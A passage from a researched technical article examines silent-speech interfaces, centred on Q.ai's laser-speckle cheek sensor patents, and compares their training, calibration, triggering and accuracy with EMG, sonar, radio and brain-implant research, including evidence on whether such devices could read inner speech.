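−0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02

The best possible value is zero, when every correct word has a probability of 1. If the network instead gave "later" a probability of only 0.01, the sum would fall to −5.52. The objective penalizes a network heavily for giving a correct word a very low probability. The sum depends only on the probabilities of the correct words, so confusing "down" with "town" lowers it as much as confusing it with "elephant".

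During training, the network is given the correct previous words, but in use it has only its own guesses. If it misreads "call" as "tall", it predicts the next word from that mistake, which can lead to more errors. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), a paper on recognizing audible speech, gives the same objective in almost the same words and points out this weakness. Its remedy was to feed the network a sample of its own predictions 10 percent of the time during training. Q (Cue) gives the formula without any such correction.

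### The training data

Q (Cue) writes that it gathered at least several thousand examples for the closed-vocabulary task. For transcription, it reports several thousand hours from people of varying ages, genders, ethnicities and physical disabilities. By comparison, Gaddy and Klein's collection, which they believed was the largest public one of its kind in 2020, contained 18.6 hours from one speaker.

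A company founded in 2022 could have collected several thousand hours of recordings by the time the application appeared in July 2023, though that would be a large amount. Fifty people recording for three hours a day would reach 3,000 hours in twenty days. The figures are less certain because the application says in one passage that several thousand examples "were gathered" and in another that they "should typically be gathered". It also doesn't specify how much of the material was silent, or whether the system was tested on people whose recordings weren't used to train it. If it wasn't, a good test result might not carry over to a new wearer.

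The processor creates more training examples by altering real ones, which is called data augmentation. It blanks the signal at random moments, removes random bands of frequencies, cuts off peaks, adds noise, and slightly speeds up or slows down the signal. These changes imitate lost images, an overloaded sensor and different speaking rates. They don't imitate an earpiece that sits a few millimetres lower than it did the day before or a cheek of a different shape, so the recordings would have to include enough of these differences.

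A related application by Kornblau, Wexler and colleagues, *Deciphering of detected silent speech*, takes a similar approach to new wearers. It describes comparing the features of a person's silent speech with a reference set collected from other people.

### Calibration from ordinary speech

Every device starts with the same general training and then adapts to its wearer's speech. While the wearer talks normally, a microphone records the voice and the optical sensor records the skin's movements. An ordinary speech recognizer identifies the words from the sound, so the skin recordings can be labelled without any effort from the wearer. The system uses these labelled recordings to adjust the network and choose better positions for the laser spots. Q (Cue) expects a new device to be ready within minutes.

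Makin and colleagues showed that adapting a network from one person to another can work, at least with brain signals. One participant provided only about four minutes of training speech, and the network got about 53 percent of the words wrong. The researchers significantly reduced the errors by training a network on a second participant, retraining only its first layer for the first participant, and then adjusting the whole network.

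However, people move their faces differently when they mouth words than when they speak aloud. Gaddy and Klein tested the effect of this on dates and times, with a 67-word vocabulary. When they trained their system only on EMG from audible speech and used it on silent speech, listeners got 64 percent of the words in the synthetic voice wrong. Adding silent recordings to the training reduced this to 4 percent. They attribute the difference partly to the still vocal folds and partly to changes people make in their articulation to suppress sound.

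The optical signal may have the same problem, since the voice itself shakes the skin and that vibration disappears in silent speech. Calibrating on ordinary conversation is convenient but probably not enough. Gaddy and Klein recorded some sentences both aloud and silently, then used software to stretch one recording in time until it matched the other, so that they could pair the silent recording with the sound of the spoken one. For a device that produces text, the wearer could simply mouth sentences shown on a screen, which would supply the correct words. Q (Cue)'s application allows for collecting both silent and audible speech from users.

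### Words that look alike

"Down" and "town" begin with the tongue in the same place. When they are spoken aloud in English, the main difference is when the vocal folds start to vibrate, which is almost at once for "d" and after a puff of air for "t". Someone who mouths the words produces neither the vibration nor the puff, so a sensor on the cheek can detect little difference between them. The same applies to "pin" and "bin" and to "coat" and "goat".

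Q (Cue) proposes limiting the recognizer to a predefined list of words and adapting that list to the wearer. If someone often writes "town" and never "gown", the software can favor "town". According to the application, a limited list significantly increases accuracy when two words move the skin in similar ways. A limited list also makes rare words harder to enter, and no personal list would separate "down" from "town", since nearly everyone uses both.

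The context of a conversation can often show which word was meant. If the person at the other end of a call asks "Where do you live, in the country?", "town" becomes much more likely. Q (Cue) would get this context by running speech recognition on the voice of the other person, who isn't wearing the device.

### A voice that plays several words at once

The words that settle an ambiguity often come later in the same sentence, and waiting for them would delay the speech in a phone call. Q (Cue) therefore suggests playing the listener a mix of the possible words. In its example, the wearer articulates "justice" and the network calculates probabilities of 50 percent for "justice", 30 percent for "practice" and 20 percent for "lattice". A synthesizer produces all three words, stretches or compresses them to the same length, and adds their sound waves together in those proportions. The listener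 is supposed to work out the right word once the sentence is complete.

Listeners can keep an uncertain sound in mind for a while. *Maintaining information about speech input during accent adaptation* (Burchill, Liu and Jaeger, 2018) reviews experiments in which people heard a word somewhere between "dent" and "tent". The sentence then continued with "in the fender" or "in the forest". Both the sound and the later word influenced which word people reported hearing, even when six to eight syllables separated them. But participants in such experiments knew which sound to attend to and where it would come, which makes the task easier than following a telephone conversation.

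Those experiments used one sound that was between "d" and "t". If two complete words were added together, a listener would probably hear overlapping words, as when two people talk at once, rather than a single ambiguous word. *Formant-Frequency Variation and Informational Masking of Speech by Extraneous Formants* explains that speech is sparse, with its energy concentrated in certain frequencies at certain moments. In a mixture of two speech signals at similar levels, one or the other usually dominates each small region of frequency and time.

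Using one synthetic voice for every word makes this worse, because listeners usually separate two talkers by the difference in their voices, and here the voices would sound identical. Brungart (2001), in *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers*, found that how much one talker interferes with another depends strongly on how similar their voices are.

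The proportions don't make the likeliest word stand out much either. If the three synthetic words are equally loud to begin with, the relative power of each is the square of its share:

"justice": 0.5² = 0.25

"practice" and "lattice" together: 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13

"Justice" would be only about 3 decibels stronger than the other two words combined, a small difference to the ear. All three words end in roughly the same "-tiss" sound, so the ending might be clear, but the beginnings, which distinguish the words, would overlap.

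The idea is more promising for "down" and "town" if the synthesizer creates one consonant with intermediate timing, as in the "dent" and "tent" experiments. Q (Cue) comes close to this when it says to mix phonemes rather than words, but its step-by-step method stretches and averages whole words. The method also has to wait for each word to end before adjusting its length, and the bidirectional network may have to wait even longer. For most calls, it would probably be more useful to say the most likely word clearly, because listeners are used to correcting an occasional wrong word from context.

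### Language models as correctors

Much of the recent progress in decoding silent speech comes from large language models, networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Q (Cue)'s application already includes a language model that supplies the sound structure and grammar of the wearer's language. A large model can use far more context, for example to rank "please sit down" as more likely than "please sit town", which looks nearly the same on the skin.

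The recognizer can produce a list of candidate sentences for the language model to choose from. Madishetty combined two EMG recognizers, merged their lists and had a model with 7 billion parameters rank the results. Combining the recognizers reduced the word error rate from 26.1 to 23.5 percent, and the full process reduced it to 18.5 percent. Choosing the best candidate every time would still have left an error rate of 9.3 percent, because some correct words were not in any candidate. Madishetty concludes that the muscle signal now limits the system more than the language model does.

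Stanford's *Multimodal machine learning for improved decoding of silent speech* describes a system that learns a shared representation of EMG and audio and also uses a large language model. The system got 12.2 percent of words wrong on silent EMG.

A language model can also rebuild a sentence from a string of phonemes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *PhonoBridge* and found that it had to learn the sensor's typical mistakes. Without special training, its word error rate was 188 percent; the rate can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors. After training on a million error-free phoneme strings, its word error rate was still 67 percent.

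The researchers then counted how often their EMG recognizer swapped, dropped or added each phoneme. They added the same kinds of errors to phoneme strings made from audiobook transcripts and trained the model on both damaged and clean examples. The error rate fell to 24.8 percent. Most of the training needs only text, which is far easier to obtain than recordings of people mouthing words. An optical device could also use this method, but it would need a record of its own sensor's mistakes, such as confusing "t" with "d".

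In *From Silent Signals to Natural Language* (2025), the language model instead edits the finished transcript, correcting its grammar and resolving ambiguities. A model that works only from the transcript can't check its corrections against the original signal, so it may replace an unusual but correct word with a more common one.

Favouring plausible language can also make a system's errors harder to notice. Makin and colleagues found that their network, trained on a small set of sentences, often inserted phrases or whole sentences from its training material. It once turned "those musicians harmonize marvelously" into "the spinach was a famous singer". A large language model would be more likely to produce a sensible sentence that the wearer never mouthed. The wearer could catch such a mistake before sending an email, but on a call the synthetic voice might already have said it.

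## Silent speech, words about to be spoken, and thought

The decoding methods described so far assume that the wearer is forming words and wants the device to read them. But people also chew, mouth the words of songs, and prepare to say things they then don't say. Descriptions of Q.ai's technology often fail to distinguish between these activities. Ynetnews, for example, wrote that the company's sensors detect skin movements "during internal speech or whispering", which groups silent thought with audible speech.

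### Four activities with similar names

| Activity | What the person does | What reaches the face |
|---|---|---|
| Mouthing words | Moves the lips, tongue and jaw much as in ordinary speech, without sound | Movement that a bystander can usually see |
| Near-motionless articulation | Deliberately forms words while keeping the face almost still | Weak muscle activity, perhaps with tiny skin movements |
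| Prevocalization | Gets ready to say a word aloud | Muscle activity just before the sound |
| Inner speech | Thinks words without intending to articulate them | Disputed, but very weak muscle activity at most |

Mouthing words and articulating them almost without moving are both silent speech and differ only in degree. Electrodes, like those in the system the MIT Technology Licensing Office describes, can detect muscle activity even when the skin above the muscle stays still, but an optical sensor needs the skin to move. A person using Q.ai's sensor would therefore probably have to articulate more strongly than someone using electrodes.

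Q (Cue)'s long specification uses the phrase "during subvocalization" for several of these activities. It defines the phrase as any speech-related activity "without utterance, before utterance, or preceding an imperceptible utterance", and gives three examples. In silent speech, the muscles form words but no air flows from the lungs. In "speaking soundlessly", some air flows but an audio sensor can't pick up the words. The third example is prevocalization.

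The examples do not include inner speech, though the definition is loose enough to cover it. *Facial movements wake up wearable* comes closer to including it, because its description says that articulation can occur even when someone "conceptualizes spoken words" with a closed mouth, and that this produces minute movements of the skin. The patent's claims do not mention inner speech.

### Words about to be spoken

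To say "boot", a person closes their lips for the "b" and may already be rounding them for the "oo" before making any sound. The specification describes voluntary prevocalization, when muscles start to form a word, and involuntary prevocalization, when they prepare to form one. It says the involuntary activity may come, for example, 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the voice.

Q (Cue) suggests using this head start to subtitle live broadcasts without delay or to translate speech as the person talks. Patent Leaderboard lists a patent called "Interpreting words prior to vocalization", granted in November 2024. At 150 words a minute, however, a word takes 0.4 seconds on average, so even a half-second head start covers little more than one word. A translator often needs more than that, for instance when the main verb comes at the end of a German sentence. The earliest movements also reveal mostly how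 a word begins, and some words, such as "boot" and "boom", begin alike. The head start could therefore shorten the delay but probably couldn't remove it.

The specification adds that, because the system can detect words before the wearer voices them, the wearer doesn't have to voice them at all. The same ability could let a device output a word that the wearer was about to say but held back.

### The argument that the device reads thoughts

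For a sensor aimed at the cheek to read inner speech, four things must all be true:

1. Inner speech activates the muscles used in speech.
2. This activity moves the skin.
3. The movement differs from word to word.
4. The sensor can distinguish those differences from everything else that moves the face.

Psychologists disagree about whether inner speech activates the speech muscles. According to the motor simulation view, inner speech is ordinary speech that the brain stops before the last step, and some of the motor command may still reach the muscles. According to the abstraction view, inner speech consists of abstract language and doesn't involve the mouth. Each view may be right some of the time, since people sometimes think in full sentences and sometimes in fragments.

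*Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?* (Nalborczyk, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 25 French-speaking students. The students said nonsense words aloud, said them inwardly while keeping as still as possible, or listened to them. Electrodes measured muscle activity in the lower lip and the zygomaticus, the smile muscle in the cheek. The results below show the average rise in activity above each person's relaxed level, in standard deviations, which measure how much the relaxed signal normally varies.

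| Task | Lower lip | Zygomaticus |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking aloud | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Inner speech | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Listening | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Lower-lip activity rose slightly during inner speech, but it rose almost as much when the students only listened. One of the forehead muscles, which play no part in forming words, was also more active than at rest. General tension or attention could therefore explain the increase. The zygomaticus didn't respond to inner speech at all, and one version of Q.ai's device relies on the skin near this muscle.

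In *Inner experience differs in rumination and distraction* (2020), Moffatt, Mitrenga and colleagues asked students to think about either their current feelings or a familiar town. The students reported more verbal thought when they considered their feelings, but their lip muscles were about equally active in both tasks. The experiment had usable recordings from only 26 people, so it could have missed a small difference. Moffatt and colleagues also cite research in which people with temporarily paralysed speech muscles still reported inner speech, so inner speech doesn't depend on muscle activity, though muscle activity may accompany it.

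These experiments measured electrical activity, so they can't show whether the skin moved. Speckle is sensitive enough that it might detect a very weak contraction near the lips. It would detect less on the cheek if the zygomaticus is as inactive during inner speech as these recordings suggest.

The evidence that the activity differs between words is also weak. Nalborczyk and colleagues chose nonsense words that should use the mouth as differently as possible, such as "mumu", which rounds the lips, and "gigi", which spreads them. When the students spoke aloud, a computer program sorted the muscle signals into the two groups of words with 85 percent accuracy. For inner speech, its accuracy was 47 percent, no better than chance. In two of the 25 students, the groups looked distinct on a graph. Those students may have articulated slightly as they thought, or the pattern may have been a coincidence.

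AlterEgo's developers reported that the MIT device recognized digits users voiced internally with a median accuracy of 92 percent. They used seven electrodes, adjusting the number and positions to get the best accuracy. Nalborczyk and colleagues placed theirs to test particular muscles and averaged each muscle's activity over a second, which discards the order of movements within a word. The tasks also differed, since AlterEgo's users deliberately voice words in silence. Its result is therefore probably evidence about near-motionless articulation, not ordinary inner speech.

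The boundary between silent speech and thought isn't sharp. Nalborczyk and colleagues expect more muscle activity if people imagine dictating words to someone, and they cite earlier research in which harder tasks increased it. A person concentrating on a difficult problem might therefore articulate slightly without noticing.

Even then, the sensor would have to separate the signal from the effects of breathing, swallowing, the pulse and an earpiece that shifts on the ear. Electrodes fixed to the skin of people sitting still couldn't distinguish two groups of very different nonsense words. Doing so with an optical sensor beside the cheek of someone going about their day would be harder. On present evidence, such a device is very unlikely to be able to read ordinary thoughts.

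Electrodes inside the brain can detect much more. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa et al., 2025) reports recordings from the motor cortex, which controls movement, in four people with severe speech loss. When three of them imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, a system decoded the sentences with word error rates of 14 to 33 percent. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the brain activity that occurs when someone tries to speak. It may be too weak to move the muscles, which would explain how words can be present in the brain without showing on the face. Even with implants, the researchers couldn't turn free thinking into intelligible sentences.

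### The laser study of inner "yes" and "no"

*Remote optical decoding of inner speech in Broca's area* (Segal, Bar and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict this. The experiment used laser speckle to tell whether a person was thinking "yes" or "no". The researchers aimed a green laser at the scalp over Broca's area, a part of the brain that helps plan speech and is usually on the left side. A deliberately out-of-focus camera about 20 centimetres away recorded the speckle pattern 1,000 times a second. The ten main participants pinned back their hair and kept their heads still in a support.

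A neural network learned general features of the patterns from nine people. The researchers then adapted the system to a tenth person using one minute of recording per word. On average, it classified 95.7 percent of 40-millisecond samples correctly.

The optics resemble Q.ai's, but the proposed source of the signal is different. Segal and colleagues suggest that activity in Broca's area changes local blood flow, which makes brain tissue pulsate and moves the scalp very slightly. Q.ai's sensor also uses speckle, but it follows muscles that pull on the skin of the cheek, so it would not necessarily pick up this signal.

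The experiment also does not show that a laser can follow a train of thought. Each recording lasted 20 seconds and contained only one of the two words. A sample of 40 milliseconds is too short to contain either word, so the system probably detected a condition that lasted throughout the recording. The same group reports separate work with 15 people and a vocabulary of four words, which is still very small.

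It is also uncertain whether the signal came from the brain. As a check, the researchers tested their classifiers on recordings from the forehead, where average accuracy was 57 percent, compared with 96 percent over Broca's area. They also calculated a ranking score, which is 1 if a classifier puts all samples of the two words in the right order, 0.5 if it guesses, and 0 if it gets the order exactly backwards. For six of the ten participants, the forehead score was 0.1 or lower, so reversing the classifier's answers would have separated the two words almost perfectly. The forehead recordings evidently differed consistently between the two words, perhaps because of slight movements or a change in posture. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for a brain signal than it appears from the accuracy figures.

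Movement can produce such a signal. In one session a participant reported moving their tongue, and the system classified the forehead recordings with 95.5 percent accuracy. This weakens the case that the signal comes from the brain, but it is mildly encouraging for Q.ai because it suggests that speckle can register small tongue movements some distance from the mouth.

The researchers also aimed the laser near the jaw muscles of three people and found no consistent difference between inner "yes" and inner "no". This small test is closer to Q.ai's arrangement than the main experiment was, and its result is evidence against reading inner speech from the lower face.

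### What AlterEgo's makers say it cannot read

MIT Media Lab's *AlterEgo*, a Q&A page about the device, says that the device cannot read minds, has no direct access to brain activity, and reads only words that the user deliberately and silently voices. The page distinguishes this silent voicing from fast silent reading. Children learn to read aloud, then voice the words internally, and have to unlearn that habit to read faster. In MIT Media Lab's *MIT is making a device that can 'hear' the words you say*, Arnav Kapur, who developed the device, says that it doesn't pick up stray words that pass through the mind.

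Kapur now runs the company that grew out of the project. In September 2025 it previewed a prototype that took notes and put questions to an AI agent, Axios reported in *Startup lets you query AI with silent speech* (2025). The company advertised the device as "near-telepathic", according to The Debrief's *MIT linked startup unveils near telepathic wearable device for silent communication*, but maintained that it records only what users consciously intend to say. UploadVR reports that experts criticized the company for presenting a muscle sensor as a brain-computer interface. In comments reproduced by Prosecution Insights, a US patent examiner objected to similar language in an application for a silent-speech headset, writing that the invention had "nothing to do with mind reading" and was closer to lip reading.

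The limits that AlterEgo's makers describe are believable because they fit the independent EMG results. But a muscle signal doesn't show why someone is articulating. A person who moves their lips while reading a private letter could produce much the same signals as a person dictating one, so the device needs another way to distinguish the two.

### Deciding which words are for the device

The simplest solution is a button, which Q (Cue) includes as an option. Its patents also describe ways to start the device with the face alone.

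*Facial movements wake up wearable* (US 11,915,705) covers a device that waits in a low-power idle mode until it detects a trigger, then begins to decipher silent speech. The description gives a blink, a slightly open mouth or a preset sequence, such as particular tongue movements, as possible triggers. Claim 1 requires a movement in the lit part of the cheek, so a blink would count only if it moved the skin there. A preset sequence is less likely to happen by accident than an open mouth, which could be a yawn, but the wearer has to remember the sequence and perform it correctly.

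Another patent, US 12,147,521, is titled "Threshold facial micromovement intensity triggers interpretation", according to Trea. The specification describes a processor that interprets movements above a set intensity and disregards weaker ones. This should help to exclude any faint movements that accompany inner speech, but it could also exclude the near-motionless articulation a wearer would use to avoid being noticed. A lower threshold makes the device more discreet to use but more likely to respond to meaningless movements.

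On 24 June 2025, Q (Cue) received US patent 12,340,808, "Initiating an action based on a detected intention to speak". One claim of the wake-up patent similarly covers a trigger that indicates an intent to speak before any speech occurs. A sensor has to infer this intention from signs that muscles are preparing for speech, and privacy law may treat that inference differently from the words themselves. The muscle activity doesn't show whether the person wants to address the device, someone else or nobody in particular.

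The patent that Apple received on 24 November 2026, US 12,810,865, covers how the wearer chooses a recipient. In its first claim, which Nebula reproduces, the wearer makes a directional gesture that identifies a second device nearby, such as a phone or watch. The system uses the gesture to choose a wireless channel, works out the silent words from the skin's movements, and sends them to that device. A gesture toward a particular device is much better evidence of intention than a twitch of the cheek. However, the claim doesn't require the wearer to check the words before they are sent, so the system could still send a badly misread sentence to the right device.

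Kunz and colleagues tested a different safeguard for their brain implant. One participant had to think a keyword before the system would decode anything else. The system correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75 percent of the time. A silent-speech device could use a mouthed keyword the same way, if the word looks unlike anything the wearer commonly mouths.

### Four everyday cases

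Someone reading silently with a still face should produce almost no movement for a cheek sensor to detect. Moffatt and colleagues cite evidence that silent reading slightly raises activity in the lip muscles, but a threshold would probably exclude any movement this caused. If the reader's lips move, the device might correctly transcribe words from the page that the reader never meant to share.

Suppose that someone in a meeting thinks of a sharp reply and decides not to give it. If they only thought the words, their cheek would probably show nothing useful. If they opened their mouth and began to form "No", a device that reads prevocalization might identify the word before they changed their mind. Sending the message would then be a mistake, even though the device had correctly detected that they intended to speak. A device that translates speech could avoid this mistake by waiting to hear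 a voice, but one that reads silent speech could not, because silent speech produces no voice.

Mouthing a song is silent speech, with clear movements and real words, so an intensity threshold would let it through. Better word recognition would only transcribe the lyrics more accurately. A language model might identify the words as lyrics, but it could do the same when someone was deliberately sending a friend a line from a song. A button, a keyword or a deliberate gesture would work better, because it would show that the person wanted to communicate.

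Chewing moves the cheek strongly and contains no words, so it too could pass an intensity threshold. A recognizer that must choose from a fixed list of commands might then mistake chewing for a command such as "next song". Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder for attempted speech with examples of inner speech labelled as silence. In tests on recorded data, it learned to ignore inner speech without getting worse at decoding attempted speech. To prevent false commands, Q.ai or Apple could similarly train a recognizer on recordings of people eating, yawning and smiling, all labelled as silence.

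### How often the device would start by mistake

Even a reliable trigger can fail often if it has enough opportunities. Suppose a wearer makes 5,000 non-speech facial movements in a day and the device mistakes 0.1 percent of them for a trigger. These numbers are invented, but the result is easy to calculate:

5,000 × 0.001 = 5 false starts a day

If the wearer also starts the device on purpose 20 times a day, one in five starts is a false start, even though the trigger ignores 99.9 percent of other movements. Cutting the error rate to 0.01 percent would mean one false start every two days, but a trigger that strict would probably miss more of the wearer's real attempts.

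A second check can help more. If the device also required a gesture, and only one false start in 100 coincided with something that looked like that gesture, it would make one mistake every 20 days. This assumes the two errors are unrelated, which they often wouldn't be, since a person who is eating moves their head and hands as well as their jaw.

Waking the sensor by mistake for a few seconds wastes a little power, but sending a half-formed reply to a colleague by mistake could do real harm. A sensible design could therefore let the sensor wake easily but ask for a deliberate confirmation before sending anything.

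## How accurately silent speech can be read

Neither Apple's confirmation that it had bought Q.ai nor Hamid's post about the company includes an accuracy figure. Q (Cue)'s 2023 application describes choosing the laser spots that keep the word error rate lowest, so the company presumably measured that rate.

Other silent speech interfaces give a rough idea of how accurate Q.ai's technology might be. Researchers have tested sonar in eyeglasses and earbuds, motion sensors, radar and electrodes. Two start-ups also presented products in late 2026. The tests differ so much that a system that gets 97 percent of words right may be less capable than one that gets 85 percent right.

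### Counting wrong words

The word error rate compares what a device wrote with what the person articulated. It adds up the substituted words (S), the missing words, or deletions (D), and the inserted words (I), and divides the total by the number of words the person articulated (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose someone mouths "set a timer for five minutes", which is six words, and the device writes "set a time for nine minutes". It has substituted two words:

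(2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 33%

The rate gives every word the same weight. "Set the timer for five minute" also scores 33 percent, but a phone would probably still set the right timer. "Set a timer for nine minutes" scores only 17 percent, even though the timer would ring four minutes late.

A low error rate can still spoil most sentences. If a device gets 12 percent of words wrong, each word has an 88 percent chance of being right. For a ten-word sentence, if the errors are independent, the chance that every word is right is:

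0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

Only about 28 percent of such sentences would need no correction. The share would be 60 percent at a word error rate of 5 percent, and 90 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

In practice, errors tend to cluster because one misread word can cause a recognizer to misread the next, so more sentences are free of errors than the formula predicts. In *M2SILENT*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) used inaudible sound to read the silent speech of several people at once. They report a word error rate of 6.5 percent and errors in 12.8 percent of word sequences. If the sequences averaged more than about two words, the errors must have clustered, because independent errors at that rate would have affected more than 12.8 percent of the sequences.

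Users may accept more errors than this arithmetic suggests. *Synthesizing Ultrasonic Echo Profiles from Text for Open-Vocabulary Silent Speech Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Pandey, Hasan and Arif in which people said they would be as willing to use silent speech with an error rate below 15 percent as with no errors at all. But the person in the 2026 paper's recordings speaks about 2.7 words a second, so a 15 percent error rate would mean about 24 wrong words a minute. People who say they would accept this might change their minds after a week of correcting messages.

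### Short lists of commands

The easiest task is to recognize one command from a fixed list. In 2023 a team at Cornell University presented EchoSpeech, a pair of glasses that send inaudible sound toward the face and record the echoes, which change as the mouth moves. In their 2026 review, Xu and colleagues list a word error rate of 4.5 percent on 31 commands. According to Freethink's *New smart glasses use sonar to read your lips*, each user has to train the glasses first, which took less than two minutes for eight music-player commands and less than five for strings of digits. The error rate therefore applies to people whose own recordings helped to train the system.

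EarCommand uses sound inside the ear canal. The jaw joint lies beside the canal, so articulating a word slightly changes the canal's shape and the echoes within it. In a test with 12 people, it had a word error rate of 10.02 percent on 32 single-word commands and 12.33 percent on 25 sentence commands, according to *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025). Xu and colleagues' table combines the two lists into 57 commands but gives only the single-word error rate, rounded to 10.0 percent.

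Vocabulary size is only part of the difficulty. EarSSR, another in-ear system, recognized 93 percent of words and phrases but 82 percent of single letters, although the alphabet has only 26. Letter names such as "B", "P" and "D" are short and move the face in similar ways. A designer who can choose the commands can avoid ones that are this similar.

A motion sensor like the one in a phone can also detect articulation. *MuteIt* (Srivastava, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) recognized 91 percent of words on average across several conditions, including walking and riding in a vehicle. *Unvoiced* (Srivastava, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) added a language model and was tested on 19 users, who completed more than 94 percent of their tasks. The word error rate was below 9 percent for over 90 percent of phrases, but this figure doesn't show how high it was for the rest.

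In *Whispering Wearables*, Srivastava, Winters and colleagues describe Microsoft's QuietSync, which combines a motion sensor on the lower part of a pair of headphones, near the ear, with electrodes that touch the skin. The electrodes can detect muscle activity that barely moves the jaw, so the combination may suit people who articulate weakly.

One of the highest recent scores comes from a device worn on the hand. *Soft Active EMG Interface for Machine Learning-Enabled Silent Speech Recognition* (Kurotaki, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with electrodes on the fingertips, which the wearer holds against the skin around the lips to give a command. The system recognized 97.2 percent of words from a 30-word vocabulary, using a separate model for each of three people. In a demonstration, silent commands made a small drone take off, move, turn and land.

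That score may be somewhat too high. Two of the three participants recorded each word only 30 times, and the researchers added slightly altered copies to bring the number up to 60. They say they set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would be six of the 30 real recordings, but they report 12 test examples per word. The test may therefore have included altered copies, which a model would recognize easily after training on near-identical recordings. The third participant recorded every word 60 times and scored 97.5 percent, so the altered copies can't explain the whole result.

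Xu and colleagues list a silent-speech result from a data set named after Sonera, Apple's other recent purchase. Magnetic sensors in an ear-worn device recognized 12 commands with 86.5 percent accuracy. EchoSpeech was more accurate and recognized more commands, but the result shows that Apple has more than one way to read silent speech without attaching electrodes to the face.

### Sentences of any kind

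Dictation is much harder than choosing a command. A recognizer makes the equivalent of three yes-or-no decisions to pick one of eight commands (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), but more than twelve to pick one word from the 4,789-word list of one recent system. Grammar and context make dictation easier, but they help least with names and numbers.

Few wearable systems without electrodes attempt this task. *Lip-Siri* (January 2026), a paper on reading lips from reflected Wi-Fi signals, noted that researchers still tested such systems on predefined words or sentences. Its method builds sentences from pieces of words, so it can recognize any sentence those pieces can form.

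Electrodes reached open vocabularies earlier. Gaddy and Klein's EMG recordings of one person became the standard test. The Stanford system mentioned earlier, described in *A Cross-Modal Approach to Silent Speech with LLM-Enhanced Recognition* (Benster, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), lowered the word error rate on the silent recordings from 28.8 to 12.2 percent. On EMG recordings of the same person speaking aloud, its error rate was 3.7 percent. The electrodes could evidently supply enough information for accurate transcription, but silent articulation was harder to read, and the collection contained less of it for training.

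The strongest recent result for a device that people might wear in public comes from Liu and colleagues, also at Cornell. Their glasses use the same kind of sonar as EchoSpeech. Two microphones record echoes from inaudible sweeps of sound, and the system calculates 200 times a second how the reflecting surfaces of the face are moving. The test consisted of 1,000 silently mouthed sentences in everyday conversational language. The researchers reduced the word error rate step by step:

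| Version of the system | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier system on the same data | 26.3% |
| New recognizer | 25.9% |
| + 104 hours of synthetic recordings | 23.6% |
| + 20 more real recording sessions | 22.2% |
| + fixed word list and statistics on word order | 18.8% |
| + language model with 4 billion parameters | 17.1% |
| + five networks combined | 14.9% |

Without a word list or language model, the glasses misread more than one word in five. The five networks in the last step differ only in their random starting points, and running all of them takes about five times as much computation as running one. A phone might be able to run all five for a short message, but this would use more battery.

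To make the synthetic recordings, the researchers cloned the participant's voice and used the clone to generate speech from lines in films and subtitles. A second network then converted the sound into the echoes that the glasses would have recorded if the participant had mouthed those lines. The benefit soon levelled off, and going from 51 to 104 synthetic hours lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Adding 20 real sessions lowered it by 1.4 points, although they contained perhaps an hour and a half of silent speech and one of the two microphones had been faulty in all of them. Part of this improvement came from also training the network to cope with a failed microphone.

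The final system is less open than the term "open vocabulary" suggests, because its fixed word list allows only the 4,789 word forms in the training text. The test sentences contain 1,684 different words, and by the researchers' count 242 of them did not occur in the main training set. If a wearer mouthed a surname that is not on the list, the system would output some other word, however clear the signal was.

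The recordings also appear to come from a single person, whom the paper calls "the corpus speaker". A thousand sentences are enough to measure how well the glasses work for that person, but not how well they would work for anyone else.

Video systems that read lips offer another comparison. Xu and colleagues list word error rates of 18.7 and 20.3 percent for two of them on LRS3, a standard collection of filmed talks. The speakers in those films talk aloud to an audience, so the task differs from silent dictation. But a sensor that records only the cheek gets less information than a camera that records the whole mouth, so it will probably need more help from context or from training on its wearer.

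### Reading words from the cheek with light

The sensor in Q.ai's patents appears to have no close published equivalent. Xu and colleagues' table of sensing methods includes cameras, depth sensors and optical sensors inside the mouth, but not laser speckle. Outside the table, they also mention wearable infrared systems, which infer the shape of the face or movement under the chin without recording a full image.

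Among earlier silent-speech devices, those worn on the ear are closest in shape to Q.ai's. *A Survey of Earable Technology* mentions several that used cameras, proximity sensors or accelerometers to recognize silent speech from movements of the cheek, tongue or ear canal. They support the idea that articulation can be read near the ear. Speckle sensors can detect smaller movements than these devices do, so the devices' scores can't show how much that extra sensitivity would help.

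The speckle study by Segal and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either, because its accuracy figures are for inner speech, not mouthed words.

### Tacit's headphones and Subvocal's glasses

On 1 December 2026, the San Francisco start-up Tacit announced headphones that turn silently mouthed words into text. They cost $499, and the company expects to ship them in autumn 2027 if US regulators authorize the radio sensors, according to Thesis9's *How Do Tacit’s Silent Speech Headphones Work?* (2026). Tacit's founders, Tyler Benster and Guy Wilson, also worked on the EMG system with the 12.2 percent error rate.

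The pair gave up electrodes despite that result. According to *Chasing silent speech* (Wilson, 2026), they spent about four years on patches that stick to the face before switching to radio in late 2023. Thesis9 reports that the patches gave a worse signal in less noticeable places. The best EMG scores may therefore depend on electrodes placed where few people would want to wear them.

Tacit's headphones send a weak radio signal from one ear through the head to the other side, and movements of the tongue, lips and jaw distort it. TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Benster kept his lips closed and moved only his tongue, and the words appeared on a screen. Reading words this way would be very hard for Q.ai's sensor, which detects the tongue only if it moves the skin. But Benster has had years to practise with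 the system, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the headphones fail.

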